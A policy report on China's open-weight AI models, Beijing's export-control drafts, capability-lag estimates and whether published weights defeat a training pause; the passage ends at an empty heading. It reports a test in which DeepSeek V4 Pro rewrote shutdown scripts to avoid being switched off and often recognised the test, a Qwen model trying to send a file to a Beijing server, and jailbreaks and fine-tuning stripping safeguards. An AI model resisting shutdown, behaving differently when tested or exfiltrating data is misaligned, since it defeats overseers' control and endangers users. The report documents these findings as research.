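# China's open-weight AI strategy and whether it defeats an international pause

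## What China's open-weight strategy is, and the argument built on it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers set during training, anyone may download, run and modify. Whoever has the weights has a working copy of the model. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders can use it only through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models closed. Since January 2025, Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have published the weights of models that come close to those in capability, and the Chinese government has encouraged this.

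Chinese officials and newspapers usually call open-weight models "open source", though the term strictly requires more than published weights. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) point out in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* that the Open Source Initiative's standard also requires the training code and data, so that others could rebuild the system. Few developers anywhere publish those. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, acknowledged in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (November 2026) that "open source" in AI mostly refers to "open weights".

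Whether people can run an open-weight model on their own hardware depends on its size. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and fills 1.56 terabytes, so it needs data-centre hardware, and most people who use it go through a hosting company. Smaller models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, run on a good laptop. In either case, the developer cannot take the model back after releasing it. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that once people have modified the files and passed them along, neither the developer nor a regulator can see where they went.

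### The argument against a pause

A pause is a halt to training AI models beyond a set limit, normally by agreement, but people use the word for quite different proposals. In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops on its own and hopes others follow. A slowdown agreed by companies slows, but does not halt, their advance of the frontier (the most capable models existing at a given time, released or not), and it binds only the companies that sign. A verified moratorium between states would halt training above the limit in every country that joined and give each some way to check on the others.

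Many people think that China's open-weight models rule out the last of these. Their argument has three premises:

1. China will keep publishing its best models.
2. Published weights make a pause ineffective.
3. China would not join one.

How much each premise matters depends on the proposal. Continued Chinese publication would be the main threat to a unilateral American pause, because Chinese labs would keep developing models that anyone in the world could download. The success of a moratorium between states would depend much more on whether China joined. If it refused, a Chinese lab could break the pause with either closed or open models, so the release of weights would matter little. If it joined and complied, its labs would have no new models above the moratorium's limit to publish, and the remaining problems would come from weights already in circulation and what people could build on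 them.

Interconnects' 2025 newsletter essay *On China's open source AI trajectory* made an early version of the claim about weights. It predicted that a spread of strong open models would make it hard to restrict "the presence or availability of many forms of AI", and argued that regulators should stop counting on control over a few releases. This prediction is about access to existing models, whereas a pause limits the training of new ones, so showing that open weights defeat a pause requires a separate argument.

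### From DeepSeek R1 to Qwen4

Chinese labs published weights before 2025, and many started by building on Llama, the open-weight model family from the US company Meta. The turning point was DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason step by step. Within days of its release, the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) also notes that DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which allows nearly any use, after limiting redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its previous model, V3. Under competitive pressure, Baidu, whose chief executive had been among China's loudest advocates of proprietary models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. By the end of that year, more than a dozen Chinese organisations were releasing powerful open-weight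 models.

Most of the dates below come from Meinhardt and colleagues or, for 2026, from the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who logs new models on his blog.

| Model | Developer | Weights published | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 671 billion |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 29 April 2025 | up to 235 billion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 11 July 2025 | 1 trillion |
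| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | 28 July 2025 | 355 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026, new version in August | 1.7 trillion (August version) |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | 753 billion |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | September 2026 | 552 billion |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | early November 2026 | same base as K3 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba | early December 2026 | 35 billion |

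Kimi K3 set off the current round of debate. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026, the day before China's leader, Xi Jinping, spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and uploaded the weights eleven days later. K3 then ranked third on the intelligence index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). According to the Kimi team's announcement, its successor, K3.1 Pro, is the same model with much more post-training (further training of an already trained model). In October K3.1 Pro ranked second on the index, behind Claude Opus 5.5, and Willison noted that no model with a planned weight release had ever ranked so high relative to the frontier.

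Moonshot sold access to both models for about a week and a half before publishing the weights, and Z.ai did so for three days with GLM-5.2. Licences have also begun to tighten again. For K2, Moonshot asked only that very large users display the model's name. For K3, it requires a separate agreement with any company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported the newest release on 4 December. It is a small model for local use, and Alibaba has kept the flagship of the same generation closed.

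It is hard to say how widely these models have spread, because anyone can run a copy without reporting it, but a few platforms publish counts. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for US developers. In July 2026 Xinhua, citing Hugging Face's data for the past year, put the Chinese share at 41%. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology counts more than 10 billion downloads worldwide, a figure that surely includes many automated and repeated downloads.

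Derivatives, which are new models made by modifying a published one, are better evidence that people are using the weights. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen in March 2026, more than for any other model family on Hugging Face. Kotasthane and colleagues give a figure of over 200,000, which they take from a July report in the Indian press. The difference may be due to growth or to a different way of counting.

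Traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many different models, is one measure of actual use. Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of its traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. People's Daily reported that Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) there in the week of 9 to 15 November 2026. The same article put usage inside China at over 500 trillion tokens a day, roughly thirty times the daily average for Chinese models on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's customers also shop around on price, so its figures probably overstate how widely cheap models are used.

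### What Beijing has committed itself to

Official support for openness predates all of these models, and the term is vaguer than it sounds in English. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI development adopted the four-character slogan "open source and openness" (开源开放) as a way of pooling the work of universities, companies and government. The 14th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2021, was the first five-year plan to mention open source. It encouraged companies to open up software code, hardware designs and application services, but neither plan deals with model weights.

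In 2023 China made open-source AI part of its foreign policy. The foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of that October and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 both promote open-source AI and "equal rights" for all countries to develop and use the technology. In August 2025 the State Council issued the "AI+" plan to spread AI through the whole economy. It encourages universities to consider open-source contributions alongside publications when they assess researchers, and it promises to help countries of the Global South build their AI capabilities. Local governments turned such goals into targets. Beijing's city government aimed for three to five advanced base models by the end of 2025 and encouraged open-source ones, provided they were "autonomous and controllable". None of these plans requires companies to publish anything.

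Xi's speech of 17 July 2026 carries the most authority. He called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", which the Wall Street Journal, among others, took as an endorsement of open-source models. Two days later Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8, after keeping the previous version closed. In *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, the analyst Alex Colville reads the speech more narrowly, as a repetition of the 2017 slogan, which covers the sharing of almost any research or technology. Xinhua had applied the slogan to AI chip architecture in March 2026. Colville concludes that the phrase is broad enough for Beijing to exclude frontier models if it ever needs to. Alibaba's reversal suggests that companies heard the speech as encouragement, but Colville's reading seems right because Xi made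 no commitment about any particular kind of model.

The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai the day before the speech, has 29 founding members. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) counts all of them, including Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Russia, as part of the Global South. The organisation is supposed to help members develop AI capacity, create an open-source ecosystem and share governance practices. Xi also pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries. Cheung and Wang compare the organisation to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, with access to models in place of loans, but it does not oblige China to keep supplying the best models. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed that frontier models should need export approval, though Brand and Lambert (2026) note in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that open-source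 technologies would get it automatically.

### Why the companies publish

Chinese AI companies adopted the open-weight strategy before the state did. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund with little or no direct government support, and Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a high-level symposium only after V3 had made the company famous. Liang has called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, took a more commercial view in March 2024, when his company's models were still closed. He said that publishing a leading model would very likely be irrational, but that laggards might do it.

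The laggards' biggest shortage is computing power. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Liang reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5% of US compute and is two years behind as a result. Cheung and Wang take the remark from a document on GitHub, so it is a secondhand report of one founder's estimate, but spending also suggests a large gap. The four largest US technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, more than eight times the total for their Chinese counterparts, which spent less than $40 billion.

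Publishing the weights is one way around the hardware shortage, since others can then run the model on their own machines. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3, because it didn't have enough hardware to meet demand. On the day the weights came out, OpenRouter was offering the model from seven providers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, describes this as unlocking capacity that others have paid for. It is less clear that publication also improves the models. Cheung and Wang write that outside developers improve them, which makes up for some of the missing hardware, but Yang has said that publication does nothing for the base model and mainly brings in customers.

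Kotasthane and colleagues reject chip scarcity as the main driver of open release. If it were, they argue, labs short of chips would publish their models and labs with plenty would keep theirs closed. Yet Alibaba, which has the largest cloud business in China, published the most models, and Meta gave away Llama without facing any export controls. That was a fair point in August 2026, but by November the pattern looked more like the one scarcity would predict. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported that Alibaba was keeping its new flagship to itself, while Moonshot, which had run out of capacity, published K3.1 Pro. A few firms are too small a sample to settle the question, but scarcity probably deserves more weight than Kotasthane and colleagues gave it.

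Foreign customers' distrust is another commercial reason to release weights. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open weights after R1. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said that a Chinese firm cannot otherwise get into the American market because "people just don't accept your API". Customers who run the weights on their own servers need not send data to China. Local hosting does not remove every concern, though. In October 2026, the Canadian company Cohere said that an open-weight Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

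The companies still expect to earn money. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that free models create demand for computing, which Alibaba Cloud sells. Moonshot has no cloud business and relies on revenue from its API and subscriptions. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) cites reports that Moonshot's API revenue tripled after K3 came out.

Kotasthane and colleagues add a more aggressive motive, which is to undermine what US labs can charge. Chinese labs do charge low prices. Moonshot sells K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and DeepSeek charges $0.60 per million output tokens for V4.1-Flash outside peak hours, as Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. It is much less clear that anyone set out to hurt American revenues, since a firm that is behind and fighting dozens of domestic rivals would cut prices anyway. Kotasthane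 and colleagues also find that US labs still have meaningful pricing power.

### Why the state encourages it

Beijing's reasons only partly overlap with these. In most accounts, the main one is to support domestic chipmakers. Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and Nvidia's hold on the market depends as much on CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips, as on the chips themselves. When a popular model's weights are public, every Chinese chipmaker can tune its hardware and software to them. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format that it said was designed for the coming generation of Chinese chips, and in spring 2026 eight Chinese chipmakers had its newest model running on the day of release. Sharma cautions that moving a Chinese model onto US chips still takes only days, so users aren't yet locked in to Chinese chips.

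Security is another motive. Ministries, banks and the military need the weights to run a model offline on confidential data, and once they have them, no foreign supplier can cut them off. At least 72 local government agencies had installed their own versions of DeepSeek's models by March 2025. But security and the chip motive are weaker reasons to publish the weights than they seem, because a Chinese bank or chipmaker could get them under a private contract without public release.

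Influence abroad, by contrast, depends on foreigners being able to obtain the model. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen, and the legal scholar Zhang Huibin argues that countries which adopt Chinese weights will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Zhang calls this using technology to carry rules. Sharma doubts that the weights alone give Beijing much leverage, since a ministry that has downloaded a model can keep it indefinitely and can still switch to an American one. She argues that the leverage comes from the next release, which the adopting country will want but does not yet have.

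## Will China keep publishing its best models?

Some Chinese companies already keep the weights of their best models private. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, publishes the weights of some models but keeps its Doubao family closed. Alibaba has gone back and forth. It sold Qwen 3 Max only through its API and did the same with the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 earlier in 2026. Over the summer it published the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max, and in November it kept Qwen4-Max closed.

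Stanford researcher Graham Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the decision on Qwen 3.6 was most likely commercial. Alibaba has more servers than any startup, and it gains when customers come to its cloud and buy other services. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports from January 2026 that Alibaba's technical team wanted to release all the weights, while management cared more about API revenue. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba compromised by publishing the weights but seeking a share of the revenue of outside companies that host the model, an approach Moonshot had tried first.

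Moonshot is divided too, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. Moonshot technicians said in May that the research team favoured open release because of what it let them build, while the marketing team wanted closed models because they bring in more revenue.

In a November report, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and concludes that "the monetization phase has begun". If that is right, Chinese companies should close more of their models as the dependence grows. But their behaviour fits this only loosely, since Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro, the highest-ranked Chinese model. Each company seems to be doing what suits its own finances. For now, the first premise holds for the best Chinese model but not for every company's best model.

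### Talks with the companies, and the idea of tiers

Webster has no doubt that the Chinese state could stop companies from publishing models they want to release, by law or by other means, and infers that officials saw no unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

Chinese officials have at least considered stepping in. In early July 2026, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank. Cheung and Wang add that officials raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. That same week, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen 2026) reported that policy analysts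 thought regulation might soon change because models like GLM-5.2 were closing in on the frontier.

Four days after Xi praised openness on 17 July, the Financial Times reported that regulators were still consulting AI and chip companies about tighter export controls, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, a consultancy, said on the Trivium China Podcast that Beijing is trying to balance the competitiveness of its models against worries about cybersecurity and control.

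Chinese legal scholars had already proposed a way to strike that balance, which they call tiered governance. Chen Bing of Nankai University set out one version in May, at a roundtable that the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court had convened. As Cheung and Wang describe it, Chen's scheme has three tiers:

1. For basic and general-purpose technology, the developer files with a regulator and may then publish.
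2. Strategic and frontier technology faces export controls and a security assessment.
3. Core technology that bears on national security stays closed in principle, or opens only within a strictly controlled scope.

Huang Li, another scholar, would base the top tier on what a model could help someone do, and proposes a negative list that would bar developers from publishing any model whose weights could help someone synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. None of these proposals was law by August, but in late July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the reasoning behind tiers to a general audience.

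A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models adds little danger, since most people lack the hardware to run them at a threatening scale and the United States, which has the hardware, also has stronger models. This argument is reasonable for hostile states but less reassuring for criminals, who can rent hardware and may not need to run a model at great scale.

The warnings became more official in September. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that China's AI regulator had warned of risks from loss of control and from the use of AI in biology. Later that month it covered version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from the standards committee TC260. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) noted that Beijing released the updated framework quietly while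 rejecting an American plan to slow frontier AI development.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Concordia AI had written about the staged release by 10 September, and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October that people could download the weights. The weights may have come as long as six weeks after the first stage, compared with three days for GLM-5.2. Such a delay gives a developer time to find and fix problems before the weights are public, and would give a ministry time to object.

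### The draft export catalogue

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of China's export-control catalogue. The catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export (prohibited) or may export only with approval (restricted). China has revised it regularly since 2001, and the commerce ministry called this revision routine and aimed at no particular country, as Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported.

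The draft adds 40 technologies, banning the export of 14 and restricting the export of 26. Of the 40, 23 are AI technologies in large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the official reasons are to keep technology from spreading improperly or slipping out of control. The ministry's main example is AI that writes and mutates malicious code to attack critical systems.

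The prohibitions are fairly narrow. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), companies could not export the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data, or of agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Some chip-design technology is also on the prohibited list. EconoTimes reports that the ministries would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering software vulnerabilities.

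These prohibitions depend on a model's training data, its users or a specific cyber function, not on its general capability. A company could therefore build the strongest model in the world from public data and still fall outside the ban, though it might need approval. But if officials read the entry on vulnerabilities broadly, the restriction would cover almost every leading model, because any model that is good at programming can find some flaws in software.

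How a model leaves the country also matters:

| Route | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign users reach the model through an API, website or app | Exempt, even if the model contains controlled technology |
| The technology is already public through open-source release or academic papers | Exempt |
| A company deploys a model containing restricted technology abroad | Covered by the controls |
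| The technology is on the prohibited list | Banned from export |

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported the different treatment of API access and overseas deployment, and Yuyuan Tantian explained it a few days later. It said that using a Chinese model online counts as receiving a service, while receiving the model itself or running it on a foreign server counts as receiving the technology. Exempting API access also suits Beijing because companies can keep earning money abroad while the weights stay on servers where the developer can change the safeguards or cut off a customer.

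The rules are less clear about weights that nobody has published yet. Xinhua reports that the exemption covers AI technology that has "already entered the public domain". This clearly protects existing open-weight models and the work that people build on them but, read literally, does not cover a new model before its release. Brand and Lambert interpret the rules as approving open-source technologies automatically, which would cover new models too, but an automatic approval can still require a company to tell the ministry first.

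The ministries have introduced advance registration, and EconoTimes reports that it applies to specified exports while the final catalogue is pending. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) points out that people around the world were already using DeepSeek, so registration did not open the foreign market to it. Registration probably matters more for the next release, which officials may now hear about in advance.

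Xinhua called the approach "tiered and categorized management", and it resembles Chen's scheme. Registration corresponds roughly to filing in Chen's bottom tier, restriction to the middle tier and prohibition to the top. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), judged that Beijing is still letting models out but making clear that it can stop them. Concordia AI similarly described the controls as "not the end of open weight" in the title of its 29 October newsletter.

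The consultation closed on 15 November, and it is unclear whether the ministries have settled on a final text. Companies have kept publishing. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro during the consultation, and Alibaba released a small Qwen4 model after it. K3.1 Pro is the stronger evidence, since these rules would probably not apply to a small model for local use.

### How risky the published models are

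A month before the newsletter on export controls, Concordia AI published an essay on whether it is safe for China to publish its best models. Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors frontier AI risks, and its measurements are relevant to that question. When the platform launched in 2025, it tracked models from 15 developers worldwide, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, as multiple models crossed a key threshold.

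Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November, is a more detailed study of a single model, the August version of V4 Pro. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the study but had no say in the tests or the findings. The testers looked at cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They compared the model with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

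In all five areas, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best closed and the best open-weight models. It could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might help a user troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA sequences.

The safeguards were a bigger problem. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers used adaptive jailbreaks, in which an attacker keeps adjusting their attempts to get around a model's refusals. External guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution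 about the shutdown result because the model often identified the scenario as a test.

These findings give some technical support to the ministries' distinction between a service and a transfer. DeepSeek can put guardrails around its own API, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The testers also used only an API, so their figures don't include what someone could do by retraining the model. Publishing the weights therefore adds risk that selling access does not, even when the model is well behind the frontier.

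### What might lead Beijing to act

Webster doubts that every risk people expect to change Beijing's mind would do so. Webster thinks officials are unlikely to worry much about one commonly predicted risk, that dissidents will use open-weight models to organise against the Communist Party. Chinese platforms check users' identities and monitor their posts, developers train some political discipline into the weights, and the most capable models can need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity.

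Cyberattacks could more plausibly lead China to stop publishing its best models. A joint US and UK government analysis found that the top Chinese models were significantly behind the top American ones in offensive cyber capability, but also that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. If a Chinese company published a model as capable as Mythos, criminals and foreign adversaries could use it to attack Chinese systems. Anthropic at first restricted Mythos to trusted organisations after using it to find long-standing vulnerabilities in widely used software. A disaster that people traced to a published Chinese model could also hurt China's reputation, which Webster compares to the recriminations over Covid.

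Webster still doubts that capability alone would lead China to stop publishing its best models. China was already vulnerable to other states' hackers, and an attacker needs expertise and computing power as well as a model. Officials might act only if they saw a group that had the skill, resources and motive to attack China and lacked only a better model.

A demonstration that a model could help design a pathogen might also alarm leaders, but they could respond without banning publication. They could require developers to leave dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Chinese experts have also told Webster that being behind is an advantage, because the Americans will probably encounter any new danger first. Beijing would then have time to block the next Chinese releases or require specific fixes before allowing them.

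CNAS expects the strain to grow because, as Chinese models approach the frontier, each open release puts more powerful capabilities beyond Beijing's control. It also warns that any system of tiers will misjudge some models, since regulators have no reliable way to measure dangerous capabilities. An open-weight model that wrongly passes is available worldwide for good. Concordia AI had trouble with a model that recognised its tests, which shows how such a mistake could happen. The lack of reliable measurement also weakens the argument for waiting on the Americans, because an incident in the United States would reveal a type of danger without showing which Chinese models share it.

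The October draft came two months after Webster's article and mostly supports it. The ministries singled out cyber tools and state secrets but kept publication possible. A serious incident could change that quickly, and Webster accepts that one might end the most advanced open releases.

### Stopping publication without stopping training

For a pause, Beijing's current preference matters less than whether it could stop publication after agreeing to do so. It very probably could, because few companies in China can train a model near the frontier, the Ministry of Commerce already meets with several of them, and registration gives the government a chance to intervene before a release. The US government has fewer means of stopping publication. Cheung and Wang note that its January 2025 export rule did not cover published weights, and that the government rescinded the rule before it took effect.

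A ban on publishing weights would hurt some companies much more than others. Alibaba could sell access from its own cloud, as it already does with Qwen4-Max, while Moonshot would lose the outside hosts that make up for its shortage of hardware. Beijing would have to be willing to impose those losses. It could do nothing about weights already in circulation, but it could agree to stop new releases.

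Ending open releases would not halt training. The October catalogue covers what leaves the country, so a company could comply fully and still train a larger model each year. Closing the models might even make a limit on training harder to check. When a developer publishes weights, outsiders can count the parameters and test the model thoroughly, and if they also know how much data went into it, they can estimate the training compute. If the developer offers only an API, outsiders can still test what the model does, as Concordia AI did with DeepSeek. If Beijing confines a model to domestic use, as it might with the most sensitive ones under tiered governance, foreign inspectors may not learn that it exists, which would give a government that meant to cheat on a pause a strong reason to keep its new models domestic.

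## What published weights do to a pause

The argument that published weights make a pause ineffective combines three separate claims. The first is that nobody can recall the weights, so everyone keeps at least the capability they provide during a pause. The second is that people can improve published models while the pause lasts. The third is that developers who trail a halted leader will catch up and then pass it.

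The floor limits what any pause can achieve, even a moratorium that every state obeys. Improvement matters most under a moratorium because it can continue after large training runs have stopped. Catch-up mainly threatens a pause by one country or a few companies.

### The floor

The guardrails that a developer can put around its own service don't apply to downloaded copies of a model. The model's training to refuse harmful requests stays in the weights, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it.

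Open-weight models that would remain available during a pause can already help attackers exploit software. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

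No pause can undo this, but without one the floor would keep rising, which is a reason to pause earlier. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take this view in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt. Their draft treaty would let people keep using existing models. They want the halt to come before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, because once such a model existed, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training.

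### How far behind open-weight models are

For its July estimate, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. The hardest tasks normally require a specialist with more than ten years' experience. AISI then looked for closed models with similar scores and counted the months between release dates. GLM-5.2 scored similarly to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

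AISI also had the models attack a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Together the two tests give a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. The result does not show that open-weight models will soon match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

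AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 together. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the best US models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average. On The Last Ones, K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, against a network with no active defenders. The best US models averaged 28.5 steps. AISI and CAISI did not convert these scores into an estimate of how many months K3 trails the best US models.

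To estimate general capability, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, CAISI uses its own set of tests, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The newest estimate, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), counts the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. The most recent figure on cyber comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI.

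| Estimate | Open-weight model | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open models as a group | Length of tasks | about 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
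| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |

How far a Chinese model appears to trail the US frontier can depend heavily on the index used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) put K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On Epoch AI's index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

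All of these figures measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. For a pause, the more important figure is how long the follower will need to reach the point where the leader stopped. Scaling01 extrapolated recent trends and estimated that Moonshot and Z.ai would each need nearly nine months from April 2026 to match Mythos Preview, with a plausible range of about six and a half to twelve and a half months.

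Published estimates of the lag also compare only released models. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement, so a leader that paused could be further ahead than these estimates suggest.

### If only US labs halt

If every US lab had stopped training on 3 December 2026 and Chinese labs had carried on, Moonshot would catch up in early March 2027 with Raschka's lag, or in early September with a lag of nine months. Scher and colleagues similarly estimated in 2025 that a US-only pause might gain around six months. China's shortage of computing power might lengthen that, but probably not to many years.

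Chinese labs would then surpass the best models of the paused labs whether or not they published their weights. If they did publish, the capability available to everyone would also rise, and American companies could download models stronger than any their own labs were allowed to train.

Published weights make it easier for developers in other countries to catch up. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China paused, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. A lab that could start from K3's weights instead of from scratch would probably need less time.

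### Whether followers depend on the leader

This timetable assumes that followers can advance without the leader. They might not be able to if they rely heavily on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model.

Chinese labs have almost certainly done some distillation. Scaling01 notes that Anthropic has traced distillation attempts to them several times. Since around August to October 2025, Chinese labs have also improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less computing power. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain K3's weak results on exploits. That would make sense if closed models refused to write exploits for ordinary customers, because a lab distilling those models could copy only the answers they gave.

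The fast progress has other explanations. Scaling01 points out that catching up is easier than leading, because the leader has already shown what works, and that labs can train specifically for the skills a popular index tests. Looking only at the two fastest-growing Chinese labs also makes the trend look steeper.

Some of K3's strengths are hard to attribute to copying. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose and reported, although Sol had come out only a week earlier. It also matched the best US model at writing fast code for AI chips. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports Moonshot's claim that K3's design makes its training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's.

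Distillation has probably shortened the lag, but nobody outside the labs knows by how much. Even a follower that depends heavily on distillation could keep learning from the halted models as long as US labs sold access to them. It might then roughly catch up and stall. Dependence on distillation therefore suggests more strongly that China would struggle to overtake a halted leader than that it would fail to catch up.

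### If all large training halts

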